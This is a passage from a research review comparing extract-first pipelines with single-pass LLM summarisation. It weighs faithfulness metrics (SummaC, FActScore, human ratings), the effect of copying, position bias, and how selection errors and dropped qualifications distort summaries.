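|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Direct | 53.48 | 78.80 | 532 | 36.61 | 71.62 |
| | LexRank | 64.24 | 77.13 | 520 | 37.11 | 70.93 |
| | One call | 59.23 | 88.45 | 382 | 38.39 | 77.20 |
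| | Two steps | 65.68 | 83.38 | 566 | 36.51 | 76.88 |
| Qwen3 8B | Direct | 47.97 | 89.99 | 491 | 37.88 | 81.57 |
| | LexRank | 59.02 | 88.65 | 650 | 37.97 | 81.73 |
| | One call | 46.54 | 85.70 | 407 | 39.39 | 85.01 |
| | Two steps | 65.73 | 91.07 | 709 | 38.23 | 86.28 |
| Qwen3 32B | Direct | 48.14 | 90.33 | 453 | 37.01 | 80.02 |
| | LexRank | 56.19 | 87.67 | 533 | 37.12 | 79.62 |
| | One call | 50.23 | 86.41 | 571 | 38.25 | 76.21 |
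| | Two steps | 60.82 | 89.98 | 620 | 36.88 | 83.36 |

The paper's headline result is the rise in SummaC for Qwen3 8B on government reports, from 47.97 to 65.73. FActScore for the same summaries rose only from 89.99 to 91.07, which means the share of unsupported facts fell from 10.0% to 8.9%. The two-step summaries were also 44% longer than the direct ones, although the prompts specified the same length for every design. If the number of facts grew in proportion, the average two-step summary contained nearly 30% more unsupported facts than the average direct one. Whether the two-step design is an improvement depends on whether the reader cares about the error rate or the number of errors.

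The other two models don't follow the same pattern. With Qwen3 32B, SummaC rose by almost 13 points, but FActScore fell slightly, from 90.33 to 89.98. Llama had by far the most unsupported facts to begin with. Two steps raised its FActScore by 4.6 points and the one-call design raised it by 9.7, with summaries 28% shorter than the direct ones, but the two-step design scored higher on SummaC. The one-call design also lowered FActScore by about four points for each Qwen model on government reports, so the Llama result doesn't generalise even within this study.

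On government reports, extracting with LexRank first raised every model's SummaC score by 8 to 11 points but lowered every model's FActScore by 1.3 to 2.7 points. Evidently, a method can score much better on SummaC even when it leaves slightly more unsupported facts in the summary.

This may be because SummaC compares each summary sentence with one source sentence at a time. A summary of the invented trial report from the previous section might say that pressure fell by 14 mmHg on the drug and 5 mmHg on the placebo. That sentence is correct, but it would probably get a low score because it combines sentences 5 and 6, and neither entails it alone. Copying the two sentences out separately would score close to the maximum. FActScore would give both versions full marks because the report supports both facts. The learned layer in SummaC-Conv may not help much, because Laban and colleagues trained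 it on the artificially corrupted summaries built for FactCC.

Ramprasad and Wallace tested this kind of weakness by adding random sentences from the source to unfaithful summaries without correcting the errors. SummaC-Conv and the specialised checkers often raised their scores at least as much for this padding as for a real correction. QuestEval and a judge based on GPT-4o mini did not.

On the meeting transcripts, by contrast, two-step summaries scored within 0.4 points of direct ones on SummaC but higher on FActScore for all three models, by 5.3 points for Llama, 4.7 for the smaller Qwen and 3.3 for the larger. Copying seems an unlikely cause, because the transcripts are full of hesitations and half-sentences, the highlights mostly restate what a speaker meant, and the summary has to answer a question in about four sentences. The two-step summaries were also slightly longer than the direct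 ones, so the models didn't gain simply by making fewer claims. These results are the study's best evidence that highlighting can reduce unsupported claims.

The study is weaker evidence that the highlights need to be source sentences, or that extraction itself produces the benefit. It also tested SumCoT, in which the model answers guiding questions about people, events and other details before it writes the summary. With Llama, SumCoT had a higher FActScore than two-step highlighting on both the reports (86.27 against 83.38) and the meetings (81.79 against 76.88). With the Qwen models, it scored level or lower. Any structured second pass over the document might produce some of the benefit.

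### When the writer sees only the extract

The writers in those two-step pipelines could still read the whole document. *A Comparative Evaluation of End-to-End and Pipeline Approaches for Summarisation* (Same, Mahamood and Kamath, 2026) tested a writer that could not, which should give it less opportunity to stray from the source. The task was to write short highlights to help someone decide whether to read a book, using its description and Amazon customer reviews. Some highlights had a broad target, such as the book's subject, its author or the works that preceded it. Others had a specific one, such as "Novels set in Edinburgh".

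Six open models, a smaller and a larger one from each of the GPT-OSS, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families, wrote highlights both in a single pass and with a pipeline that extracted evidence first. In the single pass, the model received the description and reviews. The pipeline first dropped reviews of 25 words or fewer, then 1,091 more whose tone didn't match their star rating. A separate model, gpt-5-thinking-nano, matched the remaining sentences to targets, and the writing model received only the sentences for its target, with the same prompt as in the single pass.

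Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 5,488 highlights against the full description and reviews. It accepted faithful paraphrases, did not penalise omissions, and failed any highlight with a substantive claim that the source contradicted or did not support. Same and colleagues count contradictions separately from hallucinations, as Durmus and colleagues do.

| Target | Fully faithful, single pass | Fully faithful, pipeline | Hallucination, single pass | Hallucination, pipeline | Contradiction, single pass | Contradiction, pipeline |
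|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 73.8% | 77.4% | 13.9% | 10.1% | 10.5% | 11.0% |
| Broad | 69.7% | 75.6% | 17.0% | 11.6% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Specific | 87.0% | 85.3% | 4.0% | 3.4% | 8.7% | 10.8% |

The pipeline produced fewer hallucinations but about as many contradictions. Same and colleagues suggest that the pipeline changes which material the model draws on without making the model interpret it more accurately. This explanation fits the design. A model restricted to the extracted sentences can't pick up a stray detail from an unrelated review, and the narrow set of sentences may make it less likely to add general knowledge. But it can still misinterpret the sentences it has. In one example from the paper, a pipeline highlight for *Bloodsucking Fiends* describes the novel as a continuation of itself.

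All of the benefit came from broad targets. For specific ones, the pipeline was 1.7 points less faithful, a difference small enough to be chance. The paper's proposed explanation is that a specific target already directs the model to a few relevant facts, so hallucination is unlikely in either design. If so, extraction should help least when a user asks a narrow question, though the meeting results above suggest otherwise, since those summaries also answered questions.

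When the same judge compared highlights in pairs, it preferred the single-pass version in 62.8% of the 2,938 pairs where it chose a winner. The preference was again confined to broad targets, at 65.9%, compared with 51.6% for specific ones. The judge mostly gave informativeness as its reason. Human raters in other studies have also leaned towards single-pass generation. Single-pass generation therefore produced highlights that the judge found more informative, but it also produced more invented ones. Both may have the same cause, because a vivid selling point is easier to write when the model isn't limited to the sentences chosen for one target.

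Model choice mattered much more than design. The smaller and larger Llama models were fully faithful 81.4% and 90.1% of the time, and their GPT-OSS counterparts 63.2% and 71.7%. The gap was about 18 points at either size, five times the overall effect of the pipeline. The two Qwen models were nearly equal, at 77.8% for the smaller and 76.8% for the larger. The pipeline's advantage was 2.2 points for small models and 5.6 for large ones, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Same and colleagues had expected small models to benefit most, because choosing content and writing it up at the same time should be harder for them. The results do not show that strong models benefit more, but there is no sign that the benefit disappears with size, at least up to the 120 billion parameters of the largest model tested.

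The 3.6-point gain is hard to attribute to extraction. Both methods used the same main model, but the pipeline also used a second one. The pipeline also worked from filtered reviews, and the study doesn't include a single-pass run on those reviews, which would have shown how much of the gain came from removing bad ones. The overall result is also less certain than its statistical test indicates, because the test treats all 5,488 highlights as independent although they concern only 31 books. About two thirds of the highlights came from the pipeline because it wrote more.

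Nobody compared the judge's verdicts with human ones. LLM judges are less vulnerable than SummaC to the padding trick, but they can favour claims that are true but unsupported by the source, which matters for well-known books. Ramprasad and Wallace gave GPT-4o mini source documents in which someone had altered facts from Wikipedia. It scored a true but unsupported summary above a supported one in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the sources were accurate. The judge here, Gemini, was presumably trained on a good deal of text about Graham Greene and Michael Crichton, and might pass a true statement about them that no review contains. If single-pass summaries draw on the model's memory more often than the pipeline's do, the judge would miss more of their hallucinations, and the real gap would be larger than the measured one.

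Some verdicts also look odd. According to one highlight, *Guards! Guards!* follows two earlier novels in its series. The judge marked this as a contradiction on the grounds that it called the book a prequel. The printed text doesn't call it one, although the judge may have based this on the highlight's title, which the paper doesn't print.

### How much of the gain is copying?

A summary that copies its source word for word will rarely contain an invented fact, so any method that makes a model copy more should improve faithfulness, even if the model gets no better at paraphrasing. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) worked out how to separate the effect of copying more from the effect of paraphrasing better.

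They measured extractiveness mainly by coverage, the percentage of words in a summary that come from the source. They divided the training data for a headline-writing task into four groups, from the least to the most extractive headlines, and trained a copy of BART on each group. They trained a fifth copy, the baseline, on all the data. None of the five used any technique for improving faithfulness. For 200 articles, three annotators then judged each headline on whether the article supported it.

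| Training headlines | Coverage | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Least extractive quarter | 50.25 | 71.83 |
| Second quarter | 60.57 | 79.50 |
| Third quarter | 73.64 | 86.67 |
| Most extractive quarter | 86.94 | 89.17 |
| All | 76.12 | 83.33 |

Training on more extractive examples alone raised faithfulness by 17 points. The four groups form a curve that shows how faithful a system should be at a given level of copying. Ladhak and colleagues call a system's distance above or below this curve its effective faithfulness.

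Loss truncation, a published method that drops the training examples a model finds hardest to fit, scored 87.17 for faithfulness in their test, nearly four points above the baseline. But the method made the model copy more, and copying accounts for the whole improvement. Its coverage was 79.55, and the curve formed by joining the points in the table with straight lines gives an expected faithfulness of about 87.8 at that coverage, 0.6 points above the method's score. The comparison with the baseline was also misleading because the baseline itself was almost four points below the curve.

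A system can be both less extractive and more faithful than the baseline, but only a comparison at equal extractiveness will show it. When Ladhak and colleagues used human judgements to pick the most abstractive faithful headline from the four models, faithfulness reached 98% with a coverage of only 63.55. A classifier trained to make the same choice without human help reached a faithfulness of 84.17 at a coverage of 64.58, about 2.5 points above the curve.

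They also found that automatic measures, including FactCC and an entailment score, rise with coverage. Copying can therefore raise a score either by making the summary more faithful or by suiting the measure without reducing the number of errors. None of the three pipeline studies reports coverage or any other measure of extractiveness, so nobody can place their systems on a curve like this one, though their results contain some clues.

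Evidence from the 2023 experiment strongly suggests copying. The prompt asked the model to revise an extract, which invites light editing. In the one example the paper prints, about the tightrope walker Nik Wallenda, the pipeline's summary has 116 words, 84 of them in three sentences taken unchanged from the article. The single-pass summary has 75 words and paraphrases throughout. Neither contains an obvious error. The three copied sentences don't appear in the extractive summary printed alongside, so if that was the extract the model received, it copied them from the article itself. One example can't establish how the other summaries were written, but this is the kind of difference that would raise FactCC from 6 to 52 without much change in the number of mistakes.

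On government reports, copying probably accounts for much of the rise in SummaC as well, since the LexRank results are hard to explain otherwise. Changes in FActScore range from a small loss to a gain of 4.6 points for two-step highlighting. FActScore is less sensitive to wording, but copying would still raise it, so even these gains might disappear in a comparison at equal coverage. The gains on meeting transcripts are more reliable, for the reasons given above.

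The book highlights are harder to interpret. The judge accepted paraphrases, so the pipeline couldn't have scored much higher just because its wording was closer to the source. It might still have copied more, since its writer had fewer sentences to choose from. But more copying should also have reduced contradictions, and they didn't fall. Both designs also used the same prompt, which asked for a copywriter's prose. On balance, the pipeline's writer seems more likely to have drawn on a narrower part of the source than to have copied more.

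In a smaller comparison, *GenerationPrograms* (2025), a study of question answering with citations, tested free summaries, pure extracts, and summaries written from extracts. Each summary covered one retrieved document and focused on the user's question. MiniCheck, a trained checker, gave the free summaries an average of 91.1, the extracts 94.9, and the summaries written from extracts 94.8. The rewritten versions were about as faithful as the extracts and overlapped a little more with the reference answers. The results varied across datasets. Extracts led free summaries by 8.2 points on long-form questions but trailed them by 0.5 on a set of shorter documents. Extracts should score near 100 on any measure of support, so scores of 92 suggest that either the checker or the extraction was imperfect, and a gain of three or four points is not far above that level of error.

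A fair test wouldn't be difficult to run. Researchers could prompt a single-pass model to follow the source's wording more or less closely, have people check the summaries for faithfulness, and plot the results against the amount of copying. A pipeline above that curve would be improving faithfulness in a way that an instruction to quote more could not. Coverage alone might be too crude a measure of copying, because swapping the two pressure figures in the trial report gives a false summary in which every word comes from the source. Ladhak and colleagues also define density, which is based on the length of the copied passages and would distinguish such a swap from copying whole sentences.

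The objection matters less to someone summarising a contract or a patient's notes, who may be glad of a design that copies because they want to avoid errors rather than write original prose. But they can't assume that copying makes a summary safe. *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) studies how summaries made of source sentences can still mislead, using 1,600 human-annotated examples with five types of error. In sentence 8 of the trial report, nine people stopped treatment "because of it". If a summary put that sentence directly after the one about the fall in blood pressure, readers would wrongly take "it" to mean the drug's main effect, even though every word was copied correctly.

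## How much relevant content does each design lose?

Extracting evidence first makes summaries slightly more faithful, but it also seems to make them less complete. Human raters scored summaries written with an extract about a point lower for completeness, on a five-point scale, than summaries written in a single pass. But single-pass generation also misses a good deal, especially in long documents, so the important comparison is whether extraction or single-pass generation loses more.

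### The limit that selection sets

For a restricted writer, which sees only the extract, the loss is simple arithmetic. Suppose a source contains 20 relevant facts. The selector keeps 16 of them, and the writer reports 14 of those 16. Selection recall is 16/20, or 0.80, and the writer keeps 14/16, or 0.875, of the relevant facts it receives. Multiplying the two fractions cancels the 16 and leaves 14/20:

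completeness = selection recall × share of selected facts that the writer keeps = 0.80 × 0.875 = 0.70

The writer can't keep more than all of the selected facts, so completeness can't exceed selection recall. A single pass that reports 15 of the 20 facts scores 0.75 and wins. To match it, the restricted writer would have to report 15 of its 16 facts, and to beat it, all 16. (The formula counts facts, not sentences. If the source states a fact twice, the selector can miss one of the two sentences at no cost.)

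A larger extract raises the limit on completeness but doesn't guarantee a more complete summary. Suppose the selector returns twice as many sentences and now captures 19 of the 20 facts. If the summary has to stay the same length, the writer may still report only 14 facts, leaving completeness at 0.70. To match the single pass, the writer now has to keep 79% of the selected facts instead of 94%. If the extract is the whole document, recall is 1 and the pipeline becomes a single pass preceded by an extra call.

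Chouhan and Gertz showed that real selectors face this trade-off when they tried different cutoffs on hospital notes. *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles* (2026) measured how well models performed after selection, though the task was to extract statistical evidence, not to summarise. The average F1 score was 0.20 with 5 retrieved passages, 0.23 with 10 and 0.25 with 20, compared with 0.24 for the full article. The smallest extract therefore did worse than the full article, and larger ones did about as well.

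When the models received only the passages that annotators had marked as correct, however, F1 rose to between 0.47 and 0.55. The models used these passages about twice as well on their own as within the full article. This is the best argument for selecting evidence first, but the right passages are difficult to find.

A guided writer also sees the source, so the limit isn't strict. If r is selection recall, k is the share of selected facts that the writer keeps, and m is the share of missed facts that it recovers from the source, then

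completeness = r × k + (1 − r) × m

In the example, the selector missed four facts. If the writer recovers one of them, the pipeline's completeness rises to 0.75, matching the single pass. But instructions like those of Du and colleagues discourage this, and the more closely the writer follows them, the closer m gets to zero. A guided writer that follows them perfectly is therefore as limited as a restricted one.

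### What human raters found

Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, compared a plain single-pass prompt with eight prompting strategies, all using GPT-4.1. The strategies were thinking step by step, citing source sentences, extracting sentences first, answering questions about the document, splitting it into chunks, planning, revising a draft, and choosing the best of three drafts. They also gave the plain prompt to o1, o3 and GPT-5, which are reasoning models (they work through a problem internally before answering). The test set had 100 documents from each of eight collections, ranging from short chats to book chapters.

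In the extraction strategy, the selector had to return sentences word for word, and the prompt set how many according to the document's length. For any document with more than 60 sentences, the selector had to return 14. The writer then received the extract and the full document, with instructions to preserve "essential facts supported by EVIDENCE (and consistent with DOCUMENT)". This makes it a guided writer, although the wording implies that the document is there to check facts against, not to supply further content.

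Two PhD students rated five of the systems on scientific papers, scientific tables and how-to articles from WikiHow. A GPT-based judge scored the same three collections with the same criteria.

| System | Completeness, human | Completeness, judge | Faithfulness, human | Faithfulness, judge | Conciseness, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 3.82 | 4.97 | 4.22 | 4.98 | 4.03 |
| Best of three drafts | 3.72 | 4.93 | 4.27 | 4.99 | 4.20 |
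| Splitting into chunks | 3.83 | 4.94 | 4.22 | 4.97 | 3.77 |
| Extracting first | 2.77 | 4.67 | 3.98 | 4.99 | 4.42 |
| GPT-5, plain prompt | 4.48 | 4.93 | 4.42 | 4.97 | 3.17 |

Extracting first produced the most concise summaries and by far the least complete. They scored a poor 2.77 for completeness, on a scale where 3 means that a summary misses some moderately important points and 2 means that it misses several key ideas. GPT-5's summaries were the most complete and the least concise, but GPT-5 is a different model, so only the comparison with the plain GPT-4.1 prompt isolates the effect of extraction.

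Yuan and Zhang illustrate the loss with a WikiHow article on cutting vegetables into julienne strips. The article tells the reader to square off the vegetable, slice it, stack the slices, and cut them into sticks between 1/8 and 1/16 of an inch thick. The extraction pipeline's summary tells the reader to make rectangular chunks, then says the juliennes should be fairly uniform in size. It leaves out stacking the slices and cutting them into sticks, so anyone who followed it would end up with blocks. The summaries from the plain prompt and GPT-5 both kept this step.

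Yuan and Zhang attribute the missing cutting step to the extraction. That is plausible, but they print only the summaries, not the extract, so the selector may have picked the step and the writer dropped it. The writer also had the whole article and could have restored the step. If the selector did miss it, the example shows that a guided writer may do little to repair an incomplete extract.

### How far to trust the ratings

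Length is the obvious alternative explanation. Across all eight collections, the extraction summaries averaged 23.5% of the length of the source, compared with 28.9% for the plain prompt and 36.2% for GPT-5. A shorter summary has less room for facts, whatever the design. The pattern also holds within the three rated collections:

| System | Papers: length | Papers: completeness | Tables: length | Tables: completeness | WikiHow: length | WikiHow: completeness |
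|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 6.5% | 4.05 | 63.2% | 3.60 | 31.2% | 3.80 |
| Best of three drafts | 4.7% | 3.75 | 48.6% | 3.55 | 30.9% | 3.85 |
| Extracting first | 4.1% | 2.60 | 42.9% | 2.60 | 24.0% | 3.10 |
| GPT-5, plain prompt | 10.6% | 4.50 | 89.7% | 4.50 | 39.3% | 4.45 |

Extraction shortened summaries of scientific papers the most, by 38%, and also reduced their completeness the most. It shortened WikiHow summaries by 23%, and their completeness fell half as much.

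But length can't be the whole explanation, because choosing the best of three drafts also produced short summaries. On papers and tables these were only about 15% longer than the extraction summaries, and the raters scored them about a full point higher for completeness. The julienne example points the same way. The extraction summary has 70 words, while the human-written reference has 44 and still tells the reader to stack the slices and cut again. Extraction seems to have cost content beyond what brevity required, at least with this prompt. (The tables are a strange test of it, since a table has no sentences to select.)

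The ratings probably come from a small sample. Every score for a single collection is a multiple of 0.05, which is what two raters would produce by scoring ten summaries per system in whole points, or five in half points. A full-point difference that appears in all three collections can be reliable even with so few ratings. The difference in faithfulness, 3.98 against 4.22, is much less reliable, and it reverses on the tables, where extraction scored 4.00 and the plain prompt 3.90. Raters may also have marked down incomplete summaries for faithfulness, because instructions with a missing step can mislead even if the source supports every sentence.

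Still, the result counts against the claim that extraction improves faithfulness. The gains in the earlier comparisons came from automatic measures, but here human raters gave extraction the lowest faithfulness score of the five systems. The LLM judge gave it 4.99, but scored every system between 4.97 and 4.99, so its scores don't help distinguish them. For completeness, the judge scored the extraction summaries 0.3 points lower, while the raters scored them 1.05 points lower. The judge also scored GPT-5 slightly below the plain GPT-4.1 prompt for completeness, while the raters scored it well above.

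The loss did not show up in ROUGE scores. Averaged over the eight collections, extraction scored 19.7 and the plain prompt 19.2. The reference summaries are mostly short, so omitting facts that they also omit barely lowers a system's score. The human ratings, in turn, may overstate how much the loss matters to readers who want only the gist, because the raters judged coverage of all the key points in the source.

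The study also reports AlignScore, but its tables for the separate collections look wrong. Without worked examples, the plain prompt scores 83.49 on CNN and Daily Mail articles and the best of three drafts scores 6.39, although the drafts come from the same plain prompt. The row for step-by-step prompting is identical with and without worked examples. These scores can't support an argument for or against extraction.

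### What a single pass misses

A plain prompt scored 3.82 out of 5, so single-pass generation was losing content too. *ARC* (Elaraby and Litman, 2025) measured such losses fact by fact, using documents in which people had marked the important arguments. GPT-4o split each argument into atomic facts, and an LLM judge decided whether a summary covered each fact, omitted it or got it wrong. The score is the share of an argument's facts that the summary covers correctly, averaged over all the arguments.

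On 100 Canadian legal opinions, eight open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters scored from 0.45 to 0.68. The human-written summaries scored 0.99, which Elaraby and Litman treat as the upper bound. More parameters helped only up to a point, as the 7-billion and 14-billion versions of Qwen 2.5 both scored 0.68. On 40 computer graphics papers, the models scored from 0.67 to 0.80, much closer to the human score of 0.84.

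The difference is probably due to important material being spread more thinly in the legal opinions, where sentences containing arguments make up about 8% of the text, compared with 74% in the papers. Selecting evidence first should therefore help with legal opinions. A pipeline with a selection recall of 0.90 and a writer that keeps 90% of the selected facts would score 0.81, well above the best single pass. With a recall of 0.75 and the same writer, it would score 0.68, no better than the best single pass. Elaraby and Litman didn't test a pipeline, and their results are limited by their models, which date from 2024, and by their measure, which had a correlation of 0.59 with expert ratings of coverage.

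A fact's position in the source also affects whether the summary includes it. *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models* (2023) traced word pairs in summaries back to their position in the source and found that models drew mostly on the beginning. Some of this is reasonable, since news articles put the main points first and human summaries also favour the beginning. But the models' pattern differed significantly from that of the human summaries in 51 of 55 combinations of model and dataset.

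Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, tested whether a summary's faithfulness to source material depends on where that material appears in the input. They matched each summary sentence to the document or section that best supported it, then compared faithfulness scores by position. On four of six datasets, summaries were generally more faithful to the beginning and end of the input than to the middle. They also analysed coverage separately and found a similar pattern, in which summaries included less content from the middle, or simply more from the beginning.

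The middle of a scientific paper may just be harder to summarise, so a curve like this doesn't prove that position is the cause. Wan and colleagues therefore moved the most important documents or sections to the beginning, middle or end, and had GPT-4o summarise each version. They judged importance by similarity to the human summary. The table gives the faithfulness scores.

| Source material | Average words | Original order | Most important first | Most important in the middle | Most important last |
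|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 805 | 70.1 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| Medical papers | 2,850 | 91.3 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| News articles | 4,926 | 92.2 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| Scientific papers | 5,826 | 91.3 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| Sets of 100 synthetic documents | 87,913 | 73.5 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

These results are less consistent than the curves. The middle was the worst place for important documents when the inputs were abstracts or news articles, but the best place, by about a point, for both kinds of paper. According to the paper's text, GPT-4o did best with the original order or with the important documents first, but putting them first did not give the highest score on any of the five datasets. By far the largest effect came with the longest inputs, where moving the important documents from the beginning to the end raised faithfulness by 21.9 points. Position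 clearly matters in an input of 88,000 words, but in one of 5,000 words its effect is small and varies in direction.

The measure is also weak. Wan and colleagues scored the summaries with MiniCheck, whose balanced accuracy against human labels on long documents was 63.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o did barely better as a checker, at 64.1%.

None of the remedies tested solved the problem. Telling GPT-4o to focus on the first or last documents usually made the summary more faithful to those documents, but telling it to focus on the middle worked on only two of five datasets. Three other, more elaborate methods did worse than the original prompt on every dataset: summarising each document separately and merging the results, updating a running summary as each new document arrived, and combining summaries generated from different document orders. The running summary tended to stay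 with the first document or switch to the last.

Position bias is probably weaker in newer models. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the one document that answered a question at five different positions among 20. GPT-5.2's accuracy in English varied by only 2.1 points, whereas earlier work had found drops of more than 20 points for GPT-3.5. Most models still did slightly worse when the document was in the middle, and turning on extended reasoning made performance more even across positions. However, good performance on this task doesn't guarantee good coverage in summaries. Summarising is harder because the model has no question to guide it and must decide what matters across the whole input.

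Some evidence suggests that summaries still favour whichever source comes first when the inputs are short. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 40 sets of three news articles about abortion in all six orders. The summaries were slightly closer in meaning to the first article, by 0.02 to 0.04 on BERTScore, which compares texts by the similarity of their words in context. ROUGE-L and SummaC showed no significant effect. Even a slight preference is undesirable in a summary meant to represent opposing views evenly.

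### Do selectors share the bias?

Language models don't seem to select evidence evenly from all parts of a source, so extracting first may still lose content from the middle. With even selection, the model writing the summary would avoid this problem, because it would work from a page of sentences from all over the document, too short to have much of a middle. Zhang and colleagues had already found that ChatGPT favoured the start of news articles. Wright, Mujahid and colleagues (2025) found a similar bias in much longer material, including legal documents and sets of research papers, in *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization*. They asked models to answer a question with a summary and quote the supporting passages. The true evidence was mostly spread evenly through the sources, but the models tended to miss the middle, and GPT-4o mini took a disproportionate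 share from near the start.

In that experiment the model chose the evidence and wrote the summary in a single call, so a dedicated selector might do better. Training can also help. Wright and colleagues fine-tuned models on synthetic documents, once with the sections in order and once with them shuffled so that position carried no information. Shuffling can reduce position bias, but it tended to produce worse evidence than training on ordered sections. With Llama 3.1 8B on science fiction stories, the relevance score was 17.2 before training, 35.2 after training on ordered sections and 29.4 after training on shuffled ones.

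In the same experiment, only 11% of the passages that GPT-4o mini quoted matched the source exactly, although 96% overlapped with it by at least half. A pipeline that drops every quotation it can't find word for word, as Slobodkin and colleagues' does, would have discarded 89% of these passages.

Even on short news articles, a capable model may be mediocre at choosing what to extract. *OrderSum* (2025) gave GPT-4o three worked examples and asked it to extract summaries from CNN and Daily Mail articles. GPT-4o's ROUGE scores were slightly lower than those from taking the first three sentences of each article. On three other datasets, it beat that baseline but did worse than extractors trained for the task.

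So a pipeline with a prompted selector may only move the position bias from the writing step to the selection step, where a restricted writer can't undo it. But the bias may be easier to correct in selection. LexRank ignores sentence order, so it has no position bias. A developer could also run a prompted selector on one section at a time and pool the results, which would guarantee that the middle of the document gets some attention. The poor results from summarising documents separately suggest that working in pieces is risky, but that method merges rewritten summaries, whereas pooled sentences would keep the wording of the source. None of these studies tested selecting sentences section by section.

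## How do selection errors reach the summary, and what limits them?

A selector can damage a summary in four ways. It can miss a relevant sentence, include an irrelevant one that then gets too much weight, keep a sentence without the nearby one that qualifies it, or return so little that the summarising model fills the gaps from memory. Only the last error adds content that the extract doesn't support, so a pipeline that checks its summary against the extract will miss the other three.

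Here is an invented report of a migraine trial:

> A. The trial enrolled 300 adults with frequent migraines.
> B. The main analysis covered only patients under 40.
> C. The drug cut attacks from eight a month to four.
> D. Older patients did no better on the drug than on a placebo.
> E. Two patients developed liver damage.
> F. One patient described the drug as life-changing.

Suppose the selector picks A, C and F, and a restricted writer produces this:

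> The trial enrolled 300 adults with frequent migraines. The drug halved the number of attacks, from eight a month to four. One patient called it life-changing.

The extract supports every sentence in the summary, yet the summary misstates the trial. A reader would conclude that the drug works for adults with migraine, when the report found a benefit only in those under 40. The writer couldn't have known this, because nothing in sentence C indicates what sentence B says. The summary also omits the liver damage and spends a third of its length on one patient's enthusiasm. If the writer had added that the trial lasted 12 weeks, it would have been filling a gap in the extract.

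| Error | Could a restricted writer notice? | Would a check against the extract reveal it? | Would a check against the full source reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant sentence missed | Rarely, unless another sentence refers to it | No | Only if the check looks for omissions |
| Irrelevant sentence given weight | Sometimes, if the prompt explains what the reader needs | No | Only if the check judges importance |
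| Qualifying sentence lost | Rarely | No | Yes, if the check reads the qualifying sentence too |
| Gap filled from memory | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the added detail happens to be in the source |

A guided writer has the source and could notice all four, but its instructions discourage it from looking beyond the extract.

Even a check against the full source can miss the age restriction. SummaC would give the claim about attacks a high score, because sentence C supports it almost perfectly. AlignScore is more likely to catch the omission, because one of its longer chunks would hold all six sentences. In a long report, though, the restriction could be many pages from the result and so fall in a different chunk.

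### Copied sentences that mislead

The best measurements of these errors come from summaries that contain nothing but source text. *Extractive is not Faithful*, by Zhang, Wan and Bansal, had people examine the output of 16 extractive systems on the same 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles. Of the 1,600 summaries, 30.3% had at least one of five problems:

| Problem | What goes wrong | Share of summaries |
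|---|---|---|
| Incorrect coreference | A word such as "it" or "that" now points to the wrong thing | 3.9% |
| Incomplete coreference | Such a word has nothing clear to point to | 15.4% |
| Incorrect discourse | A linking word or sentence fragment creates a false connection | 1.1% |
| Incomplete discourse | A linking word such as "but" has lost the statement it responds to | 10.7% |
| Other misleading information | The choice of sentences gives a wrong impression | 4.9% |

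According to one article, most climbers fail to reach the top of Everest and they leave their rubbish behind, and "that's why" an Indian army team plans to collect it. One system left out the rubbish, so its summary makes the failed climbs seem to be the reason for the army's expedition. Another system, which extracts fragments, attached the words "to clean up the trash" to the statement that more than 200 climbers have died.

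Two annotators labelled each summary independently, then discussed their disagreements about coreference and discourse until they agreed. Misleading impressions are more subjective, so a summary counted as misleading only if both annotators said it was. At least one of them thought so in 149 cases, and both did in 79. Two of the four annotators were co-authors of the paper.

The 30% figure overstates how often the summaries are false. Only the two "incorrect" types produce a claim that the source doesn't support, and together they affect at most 5% of summaries. The incomplete types mostly leave the reader confused, but they may do more harm in a two-stage pipeline. A reader who sees an unexplained "he" in an extract can tell that something is missing, but a writer asked for fluent prose may replace it with the wrong name, leaving the reader no sign of the error. How often writers do this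 is unknown. The selectors in the study all predate the use of large language models to choose extracts, and the annotation doesn't seem to have been repeated on extracts chosen that way.

The simplest system, which takes the first three sentences, had the fewest problems, and the two oracle systems had the most. The first three sentences stay connected because they are consecutive, while the oracle often takes sentences from the middle of an article without their context. In the ChatGPT experiment described earlier, oracle extracts made almost no difference to faithfulness scores, but the measures used there would probably have missed these problems. FactCC's correlation with the overall human labels was 0.11 and QuestEval's was 0.17.

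Similar failures occur in medical text. In Adams (2024), *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record*, expert clinicians found incorrect claims and critical omissions in machine-written summaries of hospital stays, even though the summaries copied heavily from the notes. Existing metrics missed these errors.

### How often qualifications disappear

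Language models also drop qualifications when they summarise in a single pass, so extraction isn't the only cause of this loss. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, measured the loss by its effect on investment decisions. Models compressed 300 management discussions from large American companies' quarterly filings and 297 earnings call transcripts to about 4% of their length. Two other models then read either the original or the summary and judged whether the company's prospects were good, neutral or bad.

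Reading GPT-5.4 mini's summaries instead of the original filings changed the verdict in 31.5% of cases, compared with 7.0% for rereading the originals. To find out why, Lee and colleagues split each filing into atomic facts and labelled as context those that supplied caveats, comparisons or offsetting signals. Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. Adding the missing context back to the summaries that had changed the verdict restored the original verdict in 37% of cases. Adding the same number of random or boilerplate facts restored it in 16 to 19%, so the extra length explains only part of the recovery.

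The choice of model also affected the emphasis. Some models' summaries of the same filings made the verdict on a company more favourable, and others made it less favourable. A selector could do the same by including too many sentences of one kind, and the writer could not see the balance of the original.

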